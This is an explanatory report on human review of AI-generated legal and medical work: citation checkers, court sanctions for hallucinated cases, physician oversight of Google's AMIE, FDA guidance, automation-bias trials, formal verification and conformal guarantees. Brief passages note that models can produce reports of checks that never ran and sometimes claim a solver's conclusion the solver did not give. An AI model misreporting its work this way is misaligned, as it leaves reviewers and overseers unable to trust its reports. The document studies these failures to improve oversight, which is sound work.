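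Gaps in the free database also cause false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup couldn't find. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25.0% of these, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9%. For one missing case, GPT-5 searched the web and found a federal court document that cited it. Paid databases would fill many of the gaps, but Liu and colleagues report that commercial providers charge up to $100 per query. They contrast this with Canada, where the non-profit database CanLII gives everyone free access to judgments from all the country's courts.

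A citation may have no flag because the agent never reached it. GPT-5 hit its limit of 30 steps on 29.5% of the test texts, which accounted for 36.7% of the errors it missed. Those texts had a median of two citations each, whereas the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000. A checker's report therefore needs to label unreached citations "not checked" so that lawyers don't take a missing flag as approval.

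### The State Farm filings

A lawyer can also be wrong about whether a tool checks anything. In August 2026, lawyers defending the insurer State Farm in a Los Angeles lawsuit apologised for AI hallucinations in their filings, according to CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit*, which draws on the court papers. The homeowner's lawyers had found the errors. The defence lawyer who used AI then confirmed that seven case citations across eight filings "simply didn't exist". She also found wrong case names, and quotations that weren't in the cases cited.

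She had used a legal AI tool called Irys. She wrote that she had believed the tool was connected to her firm's subscription to Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service, and had believed the citations went through an internal check. She was wrong about both. The lead lawyer told the court that he hadn't known of any AI use, but he accepted full responsibility for the filings.

The firm filed corrected versions, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1658*. A judge later ordered the lawyer to pay $999.99, one cent less than the amount that would have triggered a mandatory notice to the State Bar of California, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*.

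CalMatters doesn't report what Irys displayed, so the tool's screen may or may not have encouraged the mistake. Either way, the lawyer relied on a guess about a process she couldn't see or didn't look at. A legal tool can remove the need to guess by attaching a record to each citation, such as this invented one:

*Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767, was found on CourtListener at 14:02, and the quotation matches exactly. This copy has no page numbers, so the citation to page 767 could not be checked against it. The citator has not been run, and no one has read the case yet.

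The software should write this record from its log of lookups, because a model can generate a report of a check that never happened. The record should also stay with the draft as it moves between colleagues. The lead lawyer in the State Farm case could then have seen that AI had helped write the motions and that no one had run a citator. He would still have had to read the record, but he wouldn't have needed to know which tool his colleague had used or how it worked.

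### Who has to read the cases

In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 appeal, a California court wrote that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible attorney "has not personally read and verified". LAist's *LA attorney issued historic fine over ChatGPT fabrications* reports that 21 of the 23 case quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were made up. The court fined the lawyer $10,000 and published its opinion as a warning.

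A San Diego judge repeated that rule a few weeks later, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Concludes Filings (from >250-Lawyer Firm) Contained AI Hallucinations* (2025) reports. The judge was "deeply troubled" by the lawyers' conduct but imposed no sanctions because the other side hadn't followed the required procedure.

Under such a rule, a lawyer can use a checker as a reading aid but must still read the authorities personally. Having a colleague read them may not be enough either, as the title of Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) indicates for paralegals. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over AI-invented authorities in one brief. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The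 third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

Lawyers may also need to check the other side's citations. In *Noland*, the court declined to award sanctions payable to the opposing lawyers, partly because they hadn't alerted it to the fabrications. Verma suggests the duty to verify may come to cover an opponent's filings, but this area of law is still developing.

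In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) focuses on the result and leaves the method to firms. Its warning notice *Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, says solicitors should be assured that every case they cite is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation and advances their argument. They remain accountable for the work however they prepared it, and relying on an AI tool's output would not be a suitable defence for false citations. According to the Law Gazette, the SRA received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026.

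The notice also holds supervisors accountable for the work of the people they manage. Under the SRA's *Effective supervision guidance*, updated in June 2026, supervisors should know the matters their staff are handling, monitor a meaningful sample of the work, or do both, depending on the risks. The update also allows firms to use AI to support supervision, but an authorised individual must remain accountable for the process and the work (Legal Futures, *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*).

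Sampling works better for supervising people than for checking citations. Suppose five of a brief's 100 citations are wrong and a supervisor opens 20 at random. The chance that the sample contains none of the five is about 32%, and on average it will contain only one. A sample can help a supervisor judge whether a junior lawyer checks authorities properly, but someone still has to read the other 80.

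## Medicine: sign-off by a clinician

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google research system in which a physician must authorise any diagnosis or treatment plan before it goes to the patient. The system, guardrailed-AMIE (g-AMIE), is a new version of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), which interviews patients by text chat. g-AMIE takes a patient's history but gives no individual medical advice.

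### From interview to approval

One agent conducts the interview in three phases. It first asks about the main complaint, past illnesses, medicines and family history. Once it has enough information for a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms), it asks questions to help tell them apart. It then summarises what it has learned, invites the patient to correct it and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.

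A second agent screens every reply before the patient sees it. If a patient with a two-week cough asks whether it's pneumonia, "Probably" would be a diagnosis, so the second agent should rewrite the reply, with up to three attempts per turn. Vedadi and colleagues added this agent because they didn't consider instructions to the first one a sufficient safeguard. But the second agent is also a language model, so it can miss things.

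A third agent writes a SOAP note, a standard four-part medical record: what the patient reports (subjective), measurements and test results (objective), likely diagnoses (assessment), and proposed tests, treatment and referrals (plan). The agent also drafts a message to the patient.

The physician reviews all this in a "clinician cockpit", a screen that Google designed with 10 outpatient physicians. It shows the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or request a follow-up consultation. Because the interview is already over, the physician can review the case at any convenient time.

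A physician can check a line such as "no drug allergies" against the patient's own words in the accompanying transcript. But if g-AMIE never asked an important question, the physician has to notice that without help.

### What the physicians' review added

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE with actors who played patients in 60 scenarios. The actors also consulted two groups of clinicians who worked under the same restrictions, one of 20 early-career primary care physicians and one of 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the notes without knowing whether a person or g-AMIE had written them. Independent physicians rated the results, and an AI rater scored the diagnoses.

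| Measure | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice in the interview | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the patient message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

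g-AMIE did well against both groups, but the study offers much less evidence that the reviewers caught its mistakes. They accepted 93.3% of its messages, yet the independent physicians approved of the reviewers' decisions in only 50.0% of g-AMIE cases. When they objected, it was usually because the reviewer hadn't edited the notes appropriately.

The edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in 6.7% of scenarios and reduced it in 21.7%. Review could still be useful, because a good draft leaves less to improve, and reviewers often shortened the notes by removing the reasons for the diagnosis, which may have lowered the ratings. They also often added instructions to escalate care, such as sending the patient to hospital. But the researchers planted no errors in the notes, so the study couldn't measure what share of serious mistakes a physician would catch.

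Omissions were a problem here too. g-AMIE covered 64.2% of the "red flag" symptoms that examiners considered important to ask about, while the two groups of clinicians covered 40.0% and 51.7%.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation. The consultation times came from an earlier study, so the comparison is approximate. Typing is also slower than talking, so the time saved over an ordinary appointment may be smaller.

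Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that their study didn't replicate existing practice and probably underestimated the clinicians, who had to follow unfamiliar rules. The patients were also played by actors working from scripts, whereas real patients may forget symptoms, describe them vaguely or have several problems at once.

### A trial with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of AMIE that interviewed 100 real patients at a Boston primary care clinic between April and November 2025. The patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version told them about possible diagnoses, which g-AMIE would have left to the physician.

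It also had much closer supervision. A physician watched every conversation live by screen sharing, with instructions to interrupt if they saw a risk of harm to the patient or others, or serious distress caused by the chat. Afterwards, the physician corrected any errors with the patient. The clinician who later saw the patient received the transcript and a summary.

The supervisors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. There were only 100 conversations, so the true rate of such stops could still be around 3%. Clinic staff had also already excluded patients who needed emergency care. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%. Independent evaluators found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's diagnoses and the clinicians', but rated the clinicians' treatment plans as more practical and cost-effective.

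These results are encouraging for AMIE as an interviewer, but the study didn't test delayed sign-off, because a physician was present throughout. It also had no comparison group. The clinicians received AMIE's list before the appointment, so their diagnoses weren't independent of it.

### When US law requires a visible basis

In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device may depend on whether a physician can see the basis for its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions. Finally, it must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations",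 so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the recommendations.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued in January, explains what a developer should show to meet the fourth criterion:

- the software's purpose, and the users and patients it is for
- the medical information it needs and how to obtain it
- a plain-language account of how it reaches recommendations, the data behind it and the results of validation studies
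- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data.

The guidance isn't binding, and developers can meet the criterion in other ways. The FDA also warns against information overload and recommends "prioritizing the most decision-relevant information".

Two of its examples show how much detail it expects. One program suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics. It fails the fourth criterion because the physician can't see exactly which information it used, whether the training cases resemble their own patients, or which factors most influenced the recommendation. The other program, which ranks depression treatments using clinical studies, fails partly because it doesn't provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient.

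These requirements are hard for language models to meet, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Passages from clinical guidelines that show their publication date are a safer basis for review, because a physician can check them without relying on the model's explanation.

**Urgent decisions.** Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet the fourth criterion, because a professional "is unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis". A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart problems can therefore avoid device regulation, but one that predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours can't. The FDA links this rule to automation bias, which it says increases when people have to act urgently and can lead them to follow bad advice or miss something the software didn't flag.

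The main relaxation since 2022 is for software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list. Under the new guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements on such software "if only one option is clinically appropriate" and the other criteria are met. For example, a program could recommend one specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* identifies this as a change from the 2022 version. The FDA also moved the rule on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth, but its overall approach to them is the same, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

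The guidance gives no example of an agent that interviews patients, but it classes software as a device if the software makes recommendations to patients. That seems to cover the version of AMIE used in Boston. g-AMIE's status is less clear because it makes its recommendations to a physician.

The rules may soon become more specific. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Its proposed framework considers how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for these products' safety. The groups argue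 that developers are in the best position to evaluate them.

### When the advice is wrong

When software is not regulated as a medical device, the physician's judgement is a main defence against a bad recommendation. Several trials have tested this defence by giving physicians wrong advice.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the three unaltered recommendations had the same effect in both groups,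 the errors lowered scores on the other three cases by about 28 points.

All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. This training didn't prevent the harm. It may have reduced the harm, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial.

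Physicians can also make the same mistake as an AI without being influenced by it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured this in 260 simulated consultations with 13 physicians. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. This difference could be due to chance (*P* = 0.09). Overall, the AI's help raised how often physicians included the right diagnosis in their top three, from 62.3% to 74.6%.

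How much harm wrong advice does also depends on how often the AI is wrong:

*harm = share of AI answers that are wrong × share of those that cause the reader to make an error*

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). Pathologists lost accuracy by adopting its error in 12 of those 120 (10%), or about 0.2% of all observations. The trials with planted errors show how physicians respond to bad advice, but the advice in them is wrong far more often than a good system's would be.

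Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were correct, which may have encouraged the readers to trust the rest.

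### Whether explanations help

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of presenting GPT-4's advice. The researchers randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to one of these formats or to no AI, and each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases.

| Advice shown | Accuracy compared with no AI | Followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis was wrong |
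|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0–30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3–80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped the radiologists identify errors. Their figures support this when compared with the ranked list but not with the bare diagnosis, because radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often whether they saw the reasoning or only the diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning probably had an advantage over the bare diagnosis because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned this way (80% of cases, compared with 75%) and the radiologists were more willing to accept its correct answers.

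Spitzer and colleagues found that the advantage remained after they statistically adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy. It was no longer significant when they looked only at cases where the three formats were equally right or wrong, though this left fewer cases. The 30.4% figure is also based on only four wrong diagnoses.

The radiologists don't seem to have examined the reasoning very critically. When a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation was correct, they followed it 90.8% of the time if the explanation was also correct and 94.0% of the time if it was wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations didn't eliminate the harm from systematically biased recommendations.

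The ranked list's poor result is also relevant to the FDA's relaxation of its rule. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options can seem complete, so the reader doesn't think of a sixth. If so, allowing single recommendations may harm independent judgement less than one might expect, even though a list leaves the choice to the physician.

A warning about a specific answer seems more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. Three of the six ChatGPT recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a score and a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than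 those of the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This result shows that physicians can use a signal about where to check more carefully. The signal's value in practice depends on whether the three models can detect naturally occurring errors as well as planted ones. If they make the same mistake as ChatGPT, they could give a wrong answer a green light.

### A diagnostic agent's references

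Physicians can judge an answer by its sources instead of relying on explanations. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tests this with CORA, an agent that answers dermatology questions. CORA searches a collection of guidelines and a textbook up to three times, stopping once it decides it has enough evidence. It then gives an answer with the passages it used.

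In the study, 46 physicians who worked in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw CORA's choice and the passages it gave as references, rated whether each passage supported that choice, and could change their answer. CORA gave no written reasoning, so the physicians rated only its references. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, though some of the gain might have come from reconsidering the question.

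Three physicians rated the references for each of 192 questions. The published percentages imply the following counts, based on the majority's view.

| References | CORA's answer right | CORA's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one judged supportive | 143 | 11 |
| None judged supportive | 25 | 13 |

CORA was right in 92.9% of cases where most of the physicians thought its reference supported its answer, and in 65.8% of the others. But 11 of its 24 wrong answers also had such a reference. A developer who reported only how often physicians thought the references supported the answers would count those 11 as successes.

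Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing the answer. An on-topic page can be mistaken for support in a legal brief for the same reason.

Believing that a reference supports a wrong answer could seriously affect a physician's decision. In 48 cases, a physician had the right answer and CORA had the wrong one. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for CORA in the references, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a reference supported it.

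The study doesn't prove that the references caused these changes, because the researchers didn't vary the references at random. A physician who was already unsure might have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to switch. The numbers are also small. Even so, the results suggest that people who read the evidence can still be misled by it.

### Does the chance to review lead to review?

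The FDA's fourth criterion requires that the software be intended to let physicians review the basis of its recommendations. It doesn't require evidence that they do this, or that they catch errors when they do.

The physicians using CORA had better conditions for review than many clinicians would have. They saw at most five passages per question, with the relevant sentences highlighted, and had to rate each passage before continuing. They had also committed to their own answer first, which is one of the better-supported remedies for automation bias. They still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. These results suggest that the ability to review, though necessary for a meaningful sign-off, doesn't ensure one.

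The FDA excludes urgent decisions because a physician would have too little time to check them, but a clinic's schedule can create the same problem for routine decisions. A physician who had to approve 30 g-AMIE notes in an hour would have two minutes for each, even if the patients could safely wait longer. The developer can't fix this through the software's labelling, because the clinic controls the schedule.

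A better test would measure how physicians respond to the system's mistakes. The FDA suggests that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their product meets the fourth criterion. Such a test could include wrong recommendations and report how often physicians who were initially right kept their answer. An average can hide the cases where the clinician and the system disagree, as CORA's did. Chanda and colleagues recommend reporting results for these cases separately, especially when the system is wrong.

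g-AMIE's cockpit could hide the note until the physician has read the transcript and entered a leading diagnosis and any questions that should have been asked. This would take some of the time that g-AMIE saves, so a clinic might do it only for a random sample of cases and for those where a missed diagnosis would be most dangerous.

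## Which kinds of correctness can be guaranteed

A lawyer or physician who signs off an agent's work has accepted it, but their signature doesn't show that the work is correct. Software can establish a few properties of the work almost with certainty and limit the error rate for some others, but the rest depend on judgement.

Exact checks include searching a page for quoted words, recalculating a figure and testing whether a conclusion follows from rules written as code. They give the same answer every time, and that answer is correct if the inputs and rules are correct. Under stated assumptions, a statistical guarantee limits how often a system makes mistakes over many cases, but it doesn't identify which cases are wrong. A review by a person or an AI model gives only an estimate. *Position* (2026), a paper on combining neural networks with exact solvers, points out that replacing an exact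 checker with an AI judge makes the guarantee probabilistic, because even strong AI judges accept some wrong answers.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. For the non-compete memo, the five meanings of "correct" compare as follows.

| Meaning | Exact check | Statistical guarantee | Human or AI judgement |
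|---|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Yes, if the database holds it | Not needed | Needed if the lookup finds nothing |
| The source supports the claim | Only that the quoted words appear in it | Can limit how often answers contain unsupported claims | Needed to decide whether the passage is enough |
| The source is authoritative and current | Only that the text matches the official version on a given date | Weak, because a change in the law breaks the assumptions | Needed to weigh later cases |
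| Nothing material is missing | Only that the agent covered a fixed list | No, because filtering removes claims and can't add them | Needed, though reviewers often miss omissions |
| The conclusion follows | Yes, from the coded rules and the facts entered | Can limit the error rate on questions with known answers | Needed if the rule is open to interpretation |

### A tax rule as code

US federal law limits how much state and local tax people can deduct from their income. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, translated this rule and many others into Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. For most people in 2025, their code calculates the limit as

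*limit = max($10,000, $40,000 − 0.30 × max(0, income − $500,000))*

At an income of $550,000, the limit is $40,000 − $15,000 = $25,000, so a household that paid $32,000 in state and local tax could deduct only $25,000.

Running the code gives the answer for one household, while a proof can cover every possible income. For example, a proof checker could confirm that the limit never falls below $10,000 or rises above $40,000. But suppose the translator had entered an income threshold of $250,000, which applies to married people who file separately. The proof would still succeed, because the limit would stay between $10,000 and $40,000, but the code would let the household in the example deduct only $10,000. The proof covers the rule as encoded, so the translation from law to code can still be wrong.

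The real code contains a small simplification of this kind. According to a comment in the code, the rule depends on a modified measure of income, but the code uses the ordinary one. The two are the same for most people but can differ, for example for people who exclude foreign earnings.

A language model wrote a small function for each calculated box on a tax form. Software ran the functions on sample returns, compared every box with its expected value and sent any function that gave a different value back to the model for correction. The code written with GPT-6 got all 51 unseen returns for 2024 right. It also scored 100% on returns for 2025, compared with 66% when GPT-6 worked out the tax directly using web search. Judging by the percentages, the two 2025 tests probably used different numbers of returns, so the comparison is approximate.

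A perfect score on 51 returns does not prove that the code is correct, because those returns exercised only about 73% of its branches, the alternative paths it takes for different taxpayers. Han and colleagues therefore sampled 50 boxes from code written by Claude Opus 5.5 and compared each with a reference version. For 43 boxes, they proved that the two versions always agree. The other seven gave different results for some inputs. Six of these differences came from mistakes by Opus, and the seventh came from the reference version, which gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of $200,000. If Opus had made the same mistake, the proof of agreement would have succeeded even though both versions were wrong.

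### Translating law and policy

Tax forms are easier to translate than most legal text because they already reduce the law to arithmetic. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) studied confidentiality agreements. They relabelled 400 examples according to whether a statement follows from a clause with no added assumptions. Under this test, 71 statements originally labelled as following no longer did. One clause limited the use of information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed". It doesn't strictly follow that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state the purpose. A logic solver can't supply the assumption that it does, which a lawyer might make without noticing.

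This strictness can help a reviewer by exposing hidden assumptions, provided the solver actually runs. All five models tested sometimes reported a conclusion as if they had followed the formal logic when the solver gave a different answer. A reviewer should therefore look for the solver's output in the action log.

A program can also run without errors and still give the wrong answer. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, had models translate 100 tax cases and the relevant statutes into code. With OpenAI's o3, the programs gave 75 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and failed to run in the other ten.

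Translating a rule several times can reveal where it is unclear. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a system that does this with requirements for medical devices and treats disagreement between the versions as a sign of ambiguity. An expert can then decide what the rule means before anyone relies on the code.

### What a vendor's 99% measures

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a tool that checks chatbot answers against a company's policies. Language models translate the policy and the answer into logic, then a solver tests whether the answer follows from the policy. AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025).

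The closest figure in the company's own research measures something different. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues tested the tool on 563 questions and answers, three times each, giving 1,689 decisions. The tool approved 179 answers, ten of them wrongly.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness: share of all decisions that weren't wrong approvals | 1 − 10/1,689 | 99.4% |
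| Precision: share of approvals that were right | 169/179 | 94.4% |
| Recall: share of valid answers that the tool approved | 169/1,131 | 14.9% |

Precision is more relevant than soundness to someone reading an approved answer, because a tool that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%. The tool's precision implies that about one in 18 of its approvals was wrong. The logic solver is exact, so these errors presumably came mostly from the translation. Three AI judges that had to agree, with no solver, had nearly the same precision (92.4%) and approved about twice as many of the valid answers.

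An and colleagues argue that low recall is acceptable because unapproved answers can go to a person or back to the model for revision. In their test on an airline's refund policy, experts spent several hours correcting the coded rules. Wrong approvals then fell from two to none out of 18 invalid answers, and recall rose from 25.0% to 45.5%. With only 18 invalid answers, though, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as about 15%, and the experts had seen some of the tests while correcting the rules.

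One of the problems they found resembles the missed exception in the non-compete memo. The airline's policy first denied refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated. A later section made exceptions, including one for passengers whom the airline had refused to board. The automatic translation coded the general rule and this exception as contradictory. *Catala* (2021) describes a programming language for legislation that handles general rules and exceptions directly, but someone still has to find the exceptions in the text.

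The facts given to the tool can also be wrong. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who wants to submit homework late with a fake doctor's note. The tool might approve the late submission if the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine. Similarly, a coded version of California's non-compete law could prove that a non-compete clause is void for an employee who never sold a business to the employer, but not that the employee never sold one.

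### Limiting the error rate of factual claims

Most claims in a memo have no coded rule to test them. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to limit errors in such text with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to set a cut-off for new ones. It works in four steps:

1. Software splits each answer into separate claims and gives each claim a confidence score. One way is to generate five more answers to the same question and count how many contain the claim.
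2. People label the claims in a set of past answers as true or false. This is the calibration set.
3. For each past answer, the software finds the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim.
4. The software chooses a cut-off strict enough for the desired share of past answers, then drops every claim in a new answer that scores below it.

The guarantee is

*P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α*

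where *α* is the error rate that the user is willing to accept. Suppose a law firm has labelled 99 past memos and sets *α* at 10%. The software ranks the 99 cut-offs from lowest to highest and uses the 90th. If the next memo is like the others, the cut-off it needs is equally likely to fall anywhere in a ranking of all 100. The chance that the 90th is strict enough is therefore at least 90%. By the same reasoning, a 99% guarantee takes at least 99 labelled memos.

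The method removes some true claims along with false ones. In tests on short biographies written by GPT-4, it raised the share of answers with no false claims from about 25% to about 80%, but removed around half of the claims. On maths problems, it raised that share by about 15 percentage points and removed only about 10% of the claims.

The guarantee is also an average over many possible calibration sets, so a firm with one small set could end up with accuracy below the guaranteed level. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled only 50 answers for each task, and the share of fully accurate answers typically varied by about nine percentage points depending on which ones they used for calibration.

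The formula counts an empty answer as correct. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore also measures how often anything remains after filtering, and finds that strict targets often leave nothing useful. In the non-compete memo, the filter might first remove a tentative sentence about the exception for business sellers, and the client would then get worse advice from a memo that still satisfied the guarantee.

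### When new cases differ from old ones

The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the calibration set. More precisely, the old and new cases must be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Chen and colleagues broke this assumption by calibrating on claims written by GPT-4 and then filtering the output of a different model. Accuracy could fall below the target, especially on maths problems. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set restored accuracy but left many more answers empty.

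Clinics face the same problem when their patients differ from those in the calibration data. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) applied conformal prediction to models that predict the risk of kidney disease. The method gives a set of possible outcomes that should include the right one 90% of the time. The sets included it about 97% of the time on data similar to the calibration data, but only 22% to 25% of the time on a different group of patients. A clinic that relied on the original guarantee would miss such a fall unless it kept checking outcomes.

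In law, the change can be sudden. If a firm calibrated its filter on memos written before California's new provisions on non-competes took effect in January 2024, a confidently worded claim about the old law might still score well. The firm would need newly labelled memos before the guarantee applied again.

Several extensions address other weaknesses:

- **Dependent claims.** *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) adapts the method to reasoning in which one claim rests on another, so that the filter doesn't keep a conclusion after dropping a step it needs.
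- **Different kinds of question.** A 90% average could hide much worse results on one topic. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) gives a separate guarantee for each group of cases and combines scores from several models to keep more true claims.
- **AI judges.** *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) lets an AI judge decline to give a verdict and limits the error rate among the verdicts it does give. In every configuration tested, the observed error rate stayed at or below the target.

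These methods still depend on labelled cases that resemble the new ones. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that clinicians and regulators may find such guarantees reassuring without realising that the guarantees require large calibration sets or repeated recalibration. A 90% guarantee also applies to memos on average, so a lawyer can't treat it as a 90% chance that a particular memo is right.

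### How many errors remain after review

A simple model estimates how many errors get through a review. If *e* is the share of claims that are wrong and *d* is the share of those errors that the reviewer detects, then

*share of all claims that are wrong and pass = e × (1 − d)*

If an automatic check first catches a share *c* of the errors, the result is *e × (1 − c) × (1 − d)*, where *d* now applies to the errors that the check missed.

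Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's memos contain 1,000 claims and 50 are wrong. An automatic check catches 80% of the errors, which leaves ten errors for a human reviewer to find. A careful reviewer who catches 60% of those leaves four, while one who trusts the check and catches only 20% leaves eight.

The check is still worthwhile, because the careful reviewer working alone would have left 20 errors. But a weaker check could do harm. If having a check lowers the reviewer's detection rate from 60% to 20%, the check must catch more than half of the errors to improve on the careful reviewer working alone.

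The model also assumes that people fix every error they find. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of mistakes in US food benefits, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that AI flags. If the same rate applied to all 46 errors found by the check and the careful reviewer, about 13 errors would remain instead of four. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos often recognised a wrong rating but rarely revised their own.

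If reviewers read only part of the work, the error rate in the unread part also depends on how well the software chooses what they read. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the formula

*error rate in the unread part = e × (1 − r) / (1 − b)*

where *b* is the share of claims that people read and *r* is the share of all errors in that part. If the software selects 100 of the 1,000 claims and they contain 30 of the 50 errors, the error rate in the other 900 is 0.05 × 0.4 / 0.9, or about 2.2%. The reviewer would have read a tenth of the claims, and 20 errors would remain.

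### Why checks fail together

In practice, the same things can cause a check and a reviewer to miss an error, so multiplying their separately measured miss rates may not give the share of errors that get past both. Multiplying works only if the reviewer is as good at finding the errors that the check missed as at finding errors in general.

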